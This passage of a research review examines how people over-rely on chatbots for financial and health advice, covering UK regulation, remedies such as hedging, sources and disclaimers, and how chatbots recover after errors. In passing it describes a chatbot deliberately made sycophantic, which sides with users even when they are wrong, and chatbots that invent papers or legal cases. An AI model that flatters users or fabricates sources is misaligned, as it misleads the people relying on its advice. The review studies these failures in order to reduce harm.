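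The evidence that participants preferred the extroverted adviser is fairly strong, since the result would remain significant after correcting for the seven questions. The evidence that this adviser gave worse advice is weaker, because the researchers report no significance test for the gap between 0.12 and 0.26. They also write in the abstract that people were more satisfied with the extroverted adviser, but that difference was not significant. At the least, participants preferred an adviser that did not appear to help them more. Students in the investment game with Tobi likewise invested more when the chatbot called them "friend".

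Participants were role-playing, so it is hard to know how far these results apply to real investors. They had no money at stake, which gave them little reason to question the advice. They also knew the investor they were playing only from a description of up to 200 words, whereas a real investor knows about their own mortgage or plans to have children. On the other hand, participants could reread what their investor wanted, which many real investors have never worked out for themselves.

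The scores measure how well a share fits someone's stated preferences, not whether it makes money or belongs in their portfolio. The human expert also took no part in the discussions about companies, so the experiment can't show whether a human adviser would have led to better choices.

The sessions took place in autumn 2024 and used Llama 3.1 8B, which was a small model even then. A current model would probably notice more of the contradictions and explain the terms better. Users might not get better at judging its advice, though, because that depends mainly on what they know about investing.

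### What makes financial advice seem trustworthy?

Kapadia and colleagues separated the effect of the advice's writing style from the effect of its named source. They wrote eight scenarios about decisions such as paying off a credit card, buying travel insurance or holding too much of one company's shares. ChatGPT wrote advice for each scenario. The researchers checked it and rewrote it in the styles of a certified financial planner and an online community. All three versions made the same recommendation for the same main reasons.

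The 285 participants, all US adults, each rated four pieces of advice, which gave 1,140 ratings. Some participants saw the correct source above the advice, some saw a wrong one and some saw none.

The style of the advice had a broader effect than the label naming its source. Advice in the planner's style scored 0.33 standard deviations higher than advice in the AI style for being clear, well reasoned and relevant, and 0.25 lower for seeming harmful or misleading. People also trusted it more. A label naming a financial planner mainly made the source seem more knowledgeable. A label naming an AI made no significant difference to any of the initial ratings.

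In a final task, participants ranked all three versions for a new scenario. Of these participants, 47% put the planner's style first, 29% the online community's and 24% the AI's. The order was the same among people who saw no label. Only 7% of participants said the source had influenced their ranking, but about a third had not been shown a source.

An LLM can imitate a planner's measured tone on request. If people take that tone as a sign of expertise, a developer can raise trust in a financial chatbot without improving its advice. But the experiment can't show whether this would lead to over-reliance, because the researchers had checked the advice and meant every version to be sound, so participants who trusted the planner's style more weren't making a mistake.

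Participants were more concerned that the advice could be harmful or misleading in high-stakes scenarios. The increase was 0.44 standard deviations, a larger effect than that of any style or label. People who knew a type of decision well were less worried and more willing to follow the advice. They may have seen that it was good, or they may have felt less need to examine it.

Participants' ratings of trust were the best predictor of their "intended reliance", or how comfortable they would feel following the advice in the character's situation. The full statistical model explained 83% of the variation in it. But participants gave all these ratings within minutes of each other about the same text, so someone who liked the advice would probably score it highly on everything. They also moved no money and had no chance to think it over for a night or ask a partner. Earlier experiments found that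 such ratings are a weak guide to what people do.

### When one answer outweighs everything else

In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) use the term "heuristic collapse" for cases where an adviser knows all the relevant facts about a client but bases a decision on only one or two of them. They invented 1,000 clients who differed in age, income, savings, investment timeline, risk tolerance and other characteristics. Four of OpenAI's GPT models then built each client a portfolio from the same 20 products.

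The researchers varied the clients' characteristics almost independently of each other, so that age, for example, revealed very little about income. They then trained simple statistical models to predict the LLM's choices from the client's characteristics, and calculated how much each characteristic contributed to the predictions. If these shares are s₁, s₂ and so on, adding up to 1, the concentration is:

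feature concentration = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

With four equally important characteristics, this comes to 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. If one characteristic accounts for 88% and the other three for 4% each, it is 0.88² + 3 × 0.04², or about 0.78. GPT-4o scored 0.78 for its decisions about how much to put into shares, which the statistical model predicted well.

In most of the models, the client's stated tolerance for risk accounted for 57% to 88% of the weight in predicting the recommended portfolio. Clients who called themselves aggressive got shares and cautious ones got bonds, while income had very little effect. The weight was spread more evenly in GPT-5.4, the newest and largest model tested. Its portfolios still resembled each other more than GPT-4o's did, with an average overlap of 0.36 against 0.26, where 1 means every client got the same portfolio. When the models could search the web, they spread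 the money over more types of investment, but the portfolios of all three GPT-5.4 models became more alike.

There is no single correct portfolio for each client, and risk tolerance is supposed to matter. Ross and Lo argue only that it shouldn't determine almost the entire recommendation, since US legal standards for investment advice require advisers to consider a client's full circumstances. Their clients were also artificial. Real people who will need their money soon may describe themselves as cautious, in which case a rule based on risk tolerance would often give reasonable advice.

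People with unusual combinations of circumstances therefore probably have the most to lose, although Ross and Lo didn't test this on real clients. Suppose two people each have £50,000 and describe themselves as aggressive investors. One is 30 and saving for retirement, and the other plans to buy a house in 18 months. If a chatbot puts 80% of each person's money into shares and shares fall by 30%, each loses £12,000. The retirement saver has decades to recover the loss, but the house buyer has at most 18 months to replace nearly a quarter of the deposit.

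The home buyer might not notice the problem in advance. A chatbot can mention the house purchase in its explanation while barely adjusting the portfolio for it, and users who see their own details repeated could believe the advice is personal. Ross and Lo also gave their models a complete profile, but real users may leave out the house, as many participants in the medical trial by Bean and colleagues left out symptoms.

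### Who pays if the advice is wrong?

Many people in Britain think they have protection that they don't. On July 24, 2026, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial services, surveyed 666 people aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or would consider buying some within a year. According to the FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, 56% trusted AI tools, 46% trusted the press and 29% trusted social media influencers.

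| Belief about AI and investing | Share who held it |
|---|---|
| AI can give inaccurate information | 73% |
| Users need to check the sources it cites | 86% |
| Regulation covers AI-generated financial information (wrong) | 44% |
| It is fine to invest solely on the basis of AI output | 38% |
| Official schemes would pay compensation if AI advice went wrong (wrong) | 32% |

If all these percentages refer to the same 666 people, at least 24% believed both that users need to check an AI's sources and that it is fine to invest based on its output alone. They may have meant that AI is enough once they have checked it. The survey measured opinions, so the 38% doesn't show how many people have invested this way. The survey also included people who had never invested, and its results don't show what older savers think, who usually have more money to lose.

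The regulator says its rules don't cover general-purpose chatbots but would probably cover a tool built specifically to give financial advice. Two people could therefore get the same bad answer from different products, and only one might have a claim.

The FCA had already commissioned a wider study of how AI could change personal finance by 2030. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) reports that about 26% of consumers trust tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, and that few realise they would have no formal way to seek redress. In an April survey of 5,026 consumers, only 40% correctly said that no formal redress was available (EconoTimes, *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits*, 2026). The other 60% may include people who didn't know.

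The first of the Mills Review's seven recommendations is to "secure and adapt" the boundary of what the FCA regulates. Mills wants a study of general-purpose models within three to six months but doesn't propose extending regulation to them now, according to Kirk, Toms and colleagues (2026) in *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services*. Deloitte's *The future of AI regulation in UK financial services* (2026) adds that the study should look at how people use AI for savings, investments, pensions, mortgages and debt.

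In July, the FCA defended its existing approach, which relies on broad duties for firms and their senior managers. Those duties can apply to a bank that deploys a chatbot, but they don't help someone who asks ChatGPT about a pension. The regulator's chief data officer gave a fuller response on October 19 in *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (Rusu, 2026). She said the FCA was building six of the seven recommendations into its current work, according to EconoTimes. She also asked providers of general-purpose AI to attach "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" to financial information and advice, but set no deadline.

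The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published the same day, gives examples of good and poor practice by firms, but these create no new requirements. For now, people who use a general-purpose chatbot have the same protection as before, and it is largely up to the chatbot's developer whether they find out how little protection they have.

Some people in the industry dispute the FCA's view that people who use general-purpose AI are not receiving regulated advice. Fatchett challenges it in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, an article in Professional Adviser, a trade publication for financial advisers. Advisers have a commercial interest in the question because they must follow rules that competing chatbots don't, which is a reason for caution about the argument. But unequal rules for similar advice would be a problem for customers too.

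### What could people gain?

The main argument for chatbots is that most people have no financial adviser. Mills reports that only 9% of UK consumers use traditional financial advice, and about £300 billion sits in accounts that pay little interest. Someone who moves £10,000 from an account paying 1% to one paying 4% earns £300 more in the first year. A chatbot can suggest this knowing little about the saver, who can easily check the rates.

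Choukhmane and colleagues (2026), as described by Kapadia and colleagues, found that LLMs' recommendations broadly follow established financial principles but are less reliable on subtler questions that depend on a household's circumstances. This fits the role-play experiment, in which personalised advice helped people choose better shares if the adviser had understood them.

None of these studies tracked how much money people made or lost. The customers who complained to the CFPB about bank chatbots faced costs, but not from following bad investment advice. To measure the effect of advice, researchers would need to link people's conversations to their accounts and compare their financial results with those of similar people who got no advice or got it elsewhere.

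Companies that sell financial products have some of this data, but they also have a reason to publish only the favorable results. SoFi, a US finance company, has reported on tests of Coach, its own AI guide, and says its financial planners helped evaluate the answers. It concludes that good guidance depends on explaining trade-offs clearly, which is sensible but doesn't show that Coach's users end up better off. Advisers who test a rival chatbot and publish its mistakes have an interest in making it look bad.

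### Why financial mistakes can go uncorrected

Investors get slow and unreliable feedback. Suppose bad advice puts a saver into a portfolio that earns an average of one percentage point a year less than a suitable one, and the yearly gap has a standard deviation of five points. If the gaps are independent and normally distributed, the worse portfolio will still beat the suitable one in about 42% of years. After ten years, it has about a 26% chance of being ahead.

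A saver who judges the chatbot by results could therefore keep trusting it for a long time, even though the cost would be large. Over 30 years, £10,000 grows to about £43,200 at 5% a year but only £32,400 at 4%.

Missing personal facts cause a different kind of error, which may not depend on the market. A chatbot that recommends investing spare cash may not know that the user has a credit card balance at 25% interest. Few investments can be expected to earn that much, so paying off the card would almost certainly be better. A human adviser would normally ask about debts before recommending anything. If a user asks only which fund to buy, a chatbot may recommend a good fund without finding out that the user should probably pay off debt first.

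Some choices are also hard to undo. Mills found that people's interest in letting AI make decisions for them was strongest for debt advice, pensions and investments, where mistakes can be expensive. For example, a 60-year-old in England with a £60,000 pension pot and no other income might ask a chatbot how to withdraw all of it. The instructions could be accurate, but following them would lead to a tax bill of about £6,500 at 2026–27 rates, because only a quarter of the pot is tax-free and the other £45,000 counts as income for that year. Withdrawing £15,000 a year for four years would incur no tax, if the person still had no other income and the allowances stayed the same.

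A good chatbot would probably mention this, but a user who wanted only the steps might not get the warning or might skip it. Once they withdraw the money, they generally can't put it back and recover the tax. UK law does guard against one such mistake. Anyone who wants to exchange a final-salary pension worth more than £30,000 for a pot they can draw on must first take advice from a regulated adviser.

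People who wrongly believe they are protected are more likely to make each of these errors, because checking seems less worthwhile to them. In the earlier tax example, a check was worth up to £400. Someone who expects a compensation scheme to refund 90% of any loss would value it at only £40. They would then turn down an accountant who charges £150, even though the check is worth more than that to them because they will bear the whole loss.

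## Which ways of presenting an answer reduce over-reliance?

The FCA wants AI providers to attach disclaimers to financial answers, but developers have other ways to help users catch mistakes. A chatbot could express uncertainty, show its sources, or require users to commit to their own answer before seeing the chatbot's. Several of these methods lead people to reject more wrong answers, but they can lead people to reject more right ones too. If the chatbot is usually right, that loss may outweigh the gain.

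### Admitting doubt

Expressing uncertainty in an answer is meant to make people check it. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 404 people in the US, who each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could look things up. Most of them saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on half of the questions. In one group, half of the AI's answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". Another group saw impersonal hedges such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems".

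People who saw no hedges agreed with the AI 80.9% of the time and got 63.9% of the questions right. With first-person hedges, agreement fell to 74.8% and accuracy rose to 72.8%. Impersonal hedges also lowered agreement and raised accuracy, but not significantly. People without the AI got 74.2% of the questions right, at least as many as any other group, which is unsurprising because half of the AI's answers were wrong.

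The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so their results also show what a hedge does to a right answer.

| Share of questions people got right | Answer without a hedge | Answer with a hedge |
|---|---|---|
| First-person hedge, AI right | 92.2% | 89.2% |
| First-person hedge, AI wrong | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal hedge, AI right | 94.8% | 83.1% |
| Impersonal hedge, AI wrong | 32.8% | 48.0% |

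A first-person hedge cost people 3.0 percentage points when the AI was right and gained them 8.4 when it was wrong. If p is the chance that the hedged answer is right, the hedge changes the user's accuracy by:

8.4 × (1 − p) − 3.0 × p

First-person hedges improve users' accuracy only if the chatbot is right less than about 74% of the time. For impersonal hedges, the threshold is about 57%. If a chatbot that is right 95% of the time hedged every answer, its users would lose about 2 points of accuracy with first-person hedges and 10 with impersonal ones. These thresholds are rough because the breakdown was exploratory and its margins of error are wide, but they show why the wording must match the model's real accuracy. Hedges help when they fall on doubtful answers, and users would probably learn to ignore a chatbot that hedged everything.

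It is difficult to make a chatbot's stated confidence match its accuracy. LLMs tend to overrate their own answers, and according to Ibrahim and colleagues, reliable estimates of uncertainty are harder to compute for LLMs than for earlier predictive models. Even with a good estimate, the wording affects how much people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on answers beginning "I'm pretty sure it's" 52% of the time and on those beginning "I'm pretty confident it's" 84% of the time. The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgments per phrase, but a gap that large is unlikely to be chance.

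Hedging also makes people less willing to use a product. People who saw first-person hedges rated their willingness to use the AI at 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for those who saw none. One participant complained that the AI was "very non-committal". Developers competing for users therefore have a reason to avoid hedging, even if it makes users more accurate.

An alternative is to highlight the words the model was least certain about choosing. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared this with two other remedies. They had 400 people answer two logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and then answered again. Highlighting affected reliance less than either of the other remedies, and people liked it less than ordinary advice.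 The highlighted words are not necessarily in the claims most likely to be false.

### Explanations and sources

An explanation should help users spot faulty reasoning, and a source should let them check the facts. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested both with 308 people in the US. Participants answered eight hard factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. They saw answers from a fictional LLM that was right half the time. Each answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

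| Agreement with the LLM | When it was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people agree with the LLM more often, whether it was right or wrong. Sources without an explanation raised agreement with right answers slightly and lowered agreement with wrong ones. The rise was not statistically significant by itself, but the difference between the two effects was. Agreement with wrong answers was high throughout because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.

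Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link. When the LLM was wrong, participants answered correctly 37.0% of the time if they opened a link and 24.2% if they didn't. Those who opened links may have been more careful to begin with. They also spent about twice as long on the question, and most still got it wrong.

This result seems to conflict with the experiment by Chanda and colleagues, in which doctors often gave up a right answer when a citation seemed to support a wrong one. The results probably differ because of what the sources contained. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues used real, relevant pages that were generally accurate, so readers could often find the error. A passage that only seems relevant doesn't help readers do that. Links can also reassure people who don't open them. When the LLM was wrong and gave no explanation, people's average confidence in their final answer was 4.9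 out of 7 without sources and 5.4 with them.

Whether to add an explanation to the sources depends on how accurate the LLM is. By the figures in the table, people answer more questions correctly with sources alone if the LLM is right less than about 57% of the time, and with both above that. With an LLM that is right 90% of the time, they would get about 74% of these questions right with both and 69% with sources alone. But they would still accept fewer of the LLM's errors with sources alone, which may matter more if one error could injure someone.

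An explanation is most useful when it makes the answer easy to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided. A visible contradiction is one of the easiest errors to check. In the experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, one explanation answered "yes" to the question about Brazil but put the country's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it didn't.

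Only three of the 12 wrong explanations contained a contradiction, and the researchers hadn't planted them, so those three questions may have differed from the rest in other ways. None of the right answers contained one, so the experiment can't show whether a contradiction would also make people less likely to follow good advice. Better models will presumably contradict themselves less, so users will have one less clue to the errors that remain. The researchers suggest using software to find contradictions and highlight them for the user.

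### Making people think first

The best-known test of cognitive forcing predates current chatbots. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and choose a substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions, a quarter of which were wrong.

Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. The forcing designs made people decide for themselves, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw the suggestion.

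| Finding the ingredient with the most carbohydrates | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance by a quarter, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy didn't improve either. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people found the ingredient to replace about 72% of the time with an explanation and 67% with forcing, so forcing probably made them miss some good advice. When people had to choose both the ingredient and the best substitute, which was harder, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, and the drop was not significant. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so it's unclear from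 this experiment whether deciding first works better than waiting.

The evidence that forcing mainly helps people who enjoy mental effort, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, depends on the task. On the harder test, when the AI was wrong, the share of right answers rose from 2% to 11% among people high in the trait, while the rise from 3% to 6% among people low in it was not significant. On the easier test, which only required finding the ingredient, the two groups gained almost equally.

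People disliked the forcing designs less than the paper's summary suggests. They rated these designs significantly more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64, but their trust and their wish to use the system were not significantly lower. People who trusted or liked the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. However, the participants were paid to finish the task, while someone who has to wait 30 seconds for each answer from a chatbot can switch to another one.

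Later results are mixed. Bo and colleagues tested a version in which the LLM offered guidance but withheld the answer. On both tasks, people were better at keeping their own answers when they should have, but they took significantly longer. All participants had already answered alone, so this benefit was in addition to any from deciding first. For the most part, the three remedies reduced useful reliance along with over-reliance. In some conditions, people's confidence also rose more after they had wrongly followed or rejected the advice than after they had chosen correctly.

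*AI Watchdog* describes two other tests. In one, 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients posed a risk of violence. Three forcing methods failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on their judgments, particularly among people less inclined to enjoy effortful thinking. In the other, partial solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but complete solutions reduced it more, perhaps because partial ones leave people with too little to check.

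### Disclaimers and warning labels

Disclaimers take almost no time to read, but they have become rare in medical answers. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions, three times each, to LLMs released from 2022 to 2025. They counted the answers that explicitly said the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice.

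| Year of the model's release | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the averages don't show how widely companies differ. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, from 2024, gave a disclaimer 57.2% of the time. Across all years, disclaimers appeared in 12.6% of answers about mental health but in 4.8% of those about emergencies and 2.5% of those about drug safety, two areas where a wrong answer can do immediate harm.

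The decline doesn't necessarily mean answers became less cautious. The count excluded advice to see a doctor, which tells a patient what to do and is probably more useful than a statement about the model. The researchers also reached the models through the interface for software developers, so they would have missed any permanent notice in an app.

How much the decline matters depends on whether disclaimers change what people do. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Some saw no label, while others saw a banner above the chat throughout. The plainest banner said only that the chatbot was AI, and it made no detectable difference. A second warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong,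 and a third added that this can harm relationships and well-being.

The two explicit warnings lowered people's trust in the chatbot and made them less inclined to use it again. But people who saw the warnings were about as convinced that they had been in the right as people who saw no label, and were no more willing to repair the relationship. A company that measured only trust would have concluded that its warning worked. The results don't rule out a small effect on how right people felt. Every participant used a sycophantic chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether the labels would also make people discount fair advice.

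Of the three remedies Bo and colleagues tested, only a fixed notice urging people to verify the LLM's answers improved appropriate reliance on either task. It helped with the LSAT questions but not with the jars of beans, probably because people can check a logic answer by rereading the argument but can't count beans they can't see. If so, a disclaimer could help savers more when they ask about interest rates, which are easy to look up, than when they ask whether a portfolio suits them.

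Moving a disclaimer to a more prominent place may not do much. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) asked 52 people to rate short pieces of advice and information, and found that the disclaimer's position had no significant effect on how much they said the disclaimer influenced them. This is weak evidence, because people reported an average influence of 3.12 out of 5 even for texts that had no disclaimer. Some participants took a disclaimer as a sign of honesty and trusted the AI more. A larger experiment would need to test how common that reaction is and whether it affects what people do.

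### Friction only when it is needed

Slowing people down on every answer wastes their time when the answer is right. Liu and colleagues propose selective friction, which would interrupt users only when their behaviour suggests over-reliance, such as repeatedly pasting whole paragraphs, but they did not test any interruptions. Such behaviour is also a sign of a careless user rather than a wrong answer, and someone who pastes a correct paragraph without reading it may lose nothing.

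*Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes a system that gives reasons for the AI's answer when the user's trust is low (below 5) and reasons against it when trust is high (above 8). This could reduce both under-reliance and over-reliance. But users who trust a correct answer would also see reasons against it, which could lead some of them to reject good advice.

Another approach is to show a rating of the answer itself, as with the traffic lights that helped doctors in the trial by Qazi and colleagues. *Engaging with AI* (2025), which compared aids for high-stakes decisions, found that displaying the AI's confidence helped people follow it when it was right and rely on it less when it was wrong. These results suggest that signals about a specific answer can work better than a general warning, but only if the signals are accurate.

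False alarms are the main difficulty when errors are rare. Suppose a chatbot gets 5% of its answers wrong, and a detector flags 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. In 1,000 answers, it would flag 40 wrong answers and 95 right ones, so about 70% of the interruptions would be needless. Interrupting users for 135 answers is far better than interrupting them for all 1,000, but they might still learn to dismiss the flags, as operators of older machines did with false alarms.

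The chatbot could also withhold an answer when it is unsure. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) studied how people respond to an AI that does this. Participants made a series of personal finance decisions with an AI that advised them either every time or only sometimes. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted more of the advice when the AI gave it only sometimes, while the others tended to accept less. Apparently, the first group found it tiring to keep weighing the AI's advice against their own judgment and got a break when it gave none.

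This experiment can't show whether selective advice reduces over-reliance, because all the advice was sound and accepting more of it was an improvement. The AI also withheld advice at random, whereas a real product would try to withhold its worst answers. The result is still a warning for general-purpose assistants, because many people who ask them about money are not confident in their own knowledge. Those users might miss out on the withheld answers and also give less weight to the good advice they do get.

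### Asking for missing facts

A chatbot can give a poor answer because the user left out relevant information, as many participants did in the medical trial by Bean and colleagues. Researchers are therefore training models to recognise ambiguous requests and decide when a clarifying question is worth the user's time. The added information should reduce errors, but being asked questions can also make people less careful with the chatbot's answer.

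Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing a flat or a smart lock, all with strict requirements. For half of the participants, the chatbot asked two questions about their preferences before it answered. Of the three answers each person received, one met all the requirements and the other two each broke one. For example, someone who needed a lock within a week might get a plan that let them install it themselves, as they wanted, but with delivery in two weeks.

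| | No questions | After two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a right answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a wrong answer unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time reviewing the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

People were also more satisfied after the questions and felt the chatbot understood them better, though their general trust in it did not change. They were most likely to miss an error on a subject the chatbot had asked about, accepting 60% of those answers unchanged, compared with 43% when the error was about something else. They may have assumed that a chatbot that asked about installation would get the installation right.

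Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable. The answers that followed questions matched people's preferences, while the other group's answers were based on a preference chosen at random, so that group had more reason to ask for changes. But everyone could see on the screen the requirements that the answers broke.

The experiment fixed the number of errors in advance, so it could not measure the main benefit of clarifying questions, which is that they can prevent errors. By its figures, the questions would reduce the number of wrong answers people accept only if they prevented more than a quarter of the errors, because 39% is three-quarters of 52%. That seems achievable when a missing symptom or debt would change the answer. It is less likely when the chatbot asks about minor preferences, which could make an answer feel more personal without making it safer. A chatbot could also repeat the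 user's strict requirements next to its answer, so that the user can see, for example, that a two-week delivery misses a one-week deadline.

### How the remedies compare

The strength of evidence in this table refers to what people did with advice, and gives less weight to ratings of trust.

| Remedy | Effect on wrong advice | Effect on right advice | Cost to the user | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
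| First-person doubt | Fewer people follow it | Small loss when the hedge falls on a right answer | Little time, but people like the system less | Moderate, from one large experiment with random hedges |
| Highlighting uncertain words | Small reduction in reliance | No clear benefit | Distracting and hard to interpret | Limited |
| Explanations | More people follow it, unless checking is easy | More people follow it | Some reading | Fairly strong |
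| Sources | Fewer people follow it if the sources reveal the error | Slightly more people follow it | Time to open and read them | Moderate, but citations that seem supportive may mislead |
| Visible contradictions | Fewer people follow it | Unknown | Very little | Limited, from three explanations |
| Deciding first, waiting or asking for advice | Often fewer people follow it | Probably a small loss | Time and effort | Mixed, and the main test used a simulated AI |
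| Guidance without the answer | Fewer people follow it | Some useful advice lost | Significantly more time | Limited |
| General disclaimers | Often no change, with some benefit when people can check | Little evidence | Very little | Mixed |
| Selective warnings | Fewer people follow it if the warnings are accurate | Some loss from false alarms | Occasional interruptions | Promising with doctors, but little evidence from the public |
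| Withholding some answers | Not tested | Acceptance rises among confident users and tends to fall among others | No answer when the user may need one | Limited |
| Clarifying questions | More people follow it, though there may be less of it | More people follow it | Time to answer the questions | Moderate on acceptance, little on the net effect |

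## What should a service do when its chatbot fails or reaches its limits?

None of these remedies catches every error, so a service also needs a plan for responding to failures. The chatbot can try to recover within the conversation by admitting the failure, asking the customer to rephrase, offering a choice of topics or correcting the answer. If that doesn't work, the service can transfer the customer to a human. Most experiments on recovery measure how people feel about the chatbot afterwards, and few measure whether they got the help they needed.

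### Asking again, offering options or fetching a human

In *Conversational repair strategies to cope with errors and breakdowns*, Braggaar, Verhagen and colleagues (2023) studied 100 conversations from 2021 between customers and the Dutch-language chatbot of a public transport organisation. Communication broke down in 69 of them, and the chatbot made 117 attempts at repair. It used a handoff in 57 attempts, asked the customer to repeat or rephrase the question in 31, and offered a set of options in only 8. The most common problem with customers' messages was too much detail. One customer wrote about an aunt's symptoms and a test before asking to change the date of a ticket.

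The 69 breakdowns don't show how often chatbots fail in general, because the sample came from one organisation and left out the shortest conversations. An LLM would probably handle long messages better than this chatbot did.

The team then showed 150 people screenshots of three invented conversations that had gone wrong, each with a different repair.

| Average rating (1 to 7) | Asked to repeat | Offered options | Handed off |
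|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot | 5.02 | 5.28 | 5.57 |
| Attitude to the company | 4.81 | 5.12 | 5.62 |
| Satisfaction with the repair | 5.51 | 5.61 | 5.73 |

Differences in trust and in attitude to the company were statistically significant, but differences in satisfaction were not. The effect on trust disappeared when the researchers took participants' age into account. When participants ranked the repairs, 42% put a list of options first, 41% a handoff and 17% a request to repeat. Some said they feared an endless cycle of rephrasing. Others pointed out that a handoff can be slow and that a list of options may not include the right one.

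Every conversation in the experiment ended with the problem solved, and nobody had to wait in a queue. The ratings therefore apply to handoffs that went well, and real handoffs often go less smoothly.

A chatbot can still reasonably ask a user to rephrase once. In the bank experiment by Law and colleagues, trust fell only slightly when the chatbot understood the second attempt, but sharply when it never understood. The wording of the request also has some effect. In experiments with imagined chats, an appeal for patience made a chatbot seem warmer, and a request for simpler wording made it seem more competent. But the request for simpler wording lost this advantage after a second failure, and the choice of message hardly mattered once the chatbot had solved the problem.

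### What people want from an apology

Users often have to point out a chatbot's wrong answer before the chatbot can admit it. Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, asked 162 people to choose between apologies in three such conversations. The chatbot suggested nursing or teaching to a woman who liked problem-solving in the first, invented a research paper in the second, and got the time of a booking wrong in the third.

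A rote apology said only "I'm sorry" before the correction. An explanatory apology also explained the cause of the error, and an empathic one acknowledged its effect on the user. People preferred explanatory apologies overall, but they chose the empathic one when the chatbot had given biased career advice. Some felt that blaming the training data for the bias sounded like an excuse. When the chatbot had invented a paper, no apology was significantly more popular than another.

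Participants judged the apologies as observers, and each conversation ended with a successful correction. Their choices show which apology people prefer, but not whether it makes them more careful with the next answer. In the conversation about the invented paper, the chatbot apologised and supplied a second reference, this time to a real paper. Without checking it, the user replied, "Yes, that sounds right. Thank you!" Steven Schwartz, the lawyer in the Avianca case, also got a reassuring answer from the chatbot that had invented the cases he cited.

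The explanatory apology in that conversation did usefully warn that the chatbot answers from patterns in its training data without checking facts in real time. A user who took this seriously would look up the second paper. But an LLM's explanation of its own mistake is also generated text and can be wrong. Companies should be especially careful with a specific explanation, such as a missed time zone, unless they have confirmed it.

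### Comfort after bad health advice

An apology may do little to restore trust after a medical error. In *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?*, Chen, Luo and Yin asked 512 people in China to imagine consulting an AI doctor about fish oil supplements. Its advice conflicted with what they already knew, and average trust fell from 5.35 to 3.19 out of 7. After the AI tried to make amends, trust rose to only 3.88, recovering about a third of the loss.

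The researchers compared eight versions of the second reply. The AI blamed either itself or the patient, offered either information or comfort, and had either a human-like appearance or a plain chat window. Trust was slightly higher when the AI took the blame (3.99 against 3.77), when it offered comfort (3.98 against 3.77) and when it looked human (4.03 against 3.72).

The preference for comfort is a problem if the aim is accurate trust. The informational reply included a recommended dose and links, which a patient could check, while the comforting one promised to always be there. The most trusted of the eight versions, scoring 4.38, was a human-like doctor that blamed the patient for giving too little information and then offered comfort, neither of which made the medical advice safer. With only about 64 people per version, the exact ranking is uncertain.

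### Announcing an update

*Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* (Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, 2024) tested a message that may be even easier to misuse. In the study, 300 people identified pictures of animals or shapes with a simulated AI. Some pictures were familiar, such as a cat or a circle. Others showed a rare animal, such as a kakapo, or a shape the researchers had made up.

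The AI was right about 80% of the time in the first ten pictures, 20% in the next ten and 80% in the last ten. After the second ten, one group saw no message. Each of the other groups saw an apology, a denial of responsibility, a promise to do better or an announcement of an update to the AI's model.

The bad stretch lowered average trust from 3.9 to 3.2 out of 7 for shapes and from 4.4 to 3.7 for animals. By the end, people who had read about the update trusted the AI about 0.7 points more than people who had seen no message. They also trusted it more than participants had at the start, when it was just as accurate. An apology significantly outperformed only a denial, and a promise did no better than saying nothing. One participant said, "It's a machine so its promise is not authentic."

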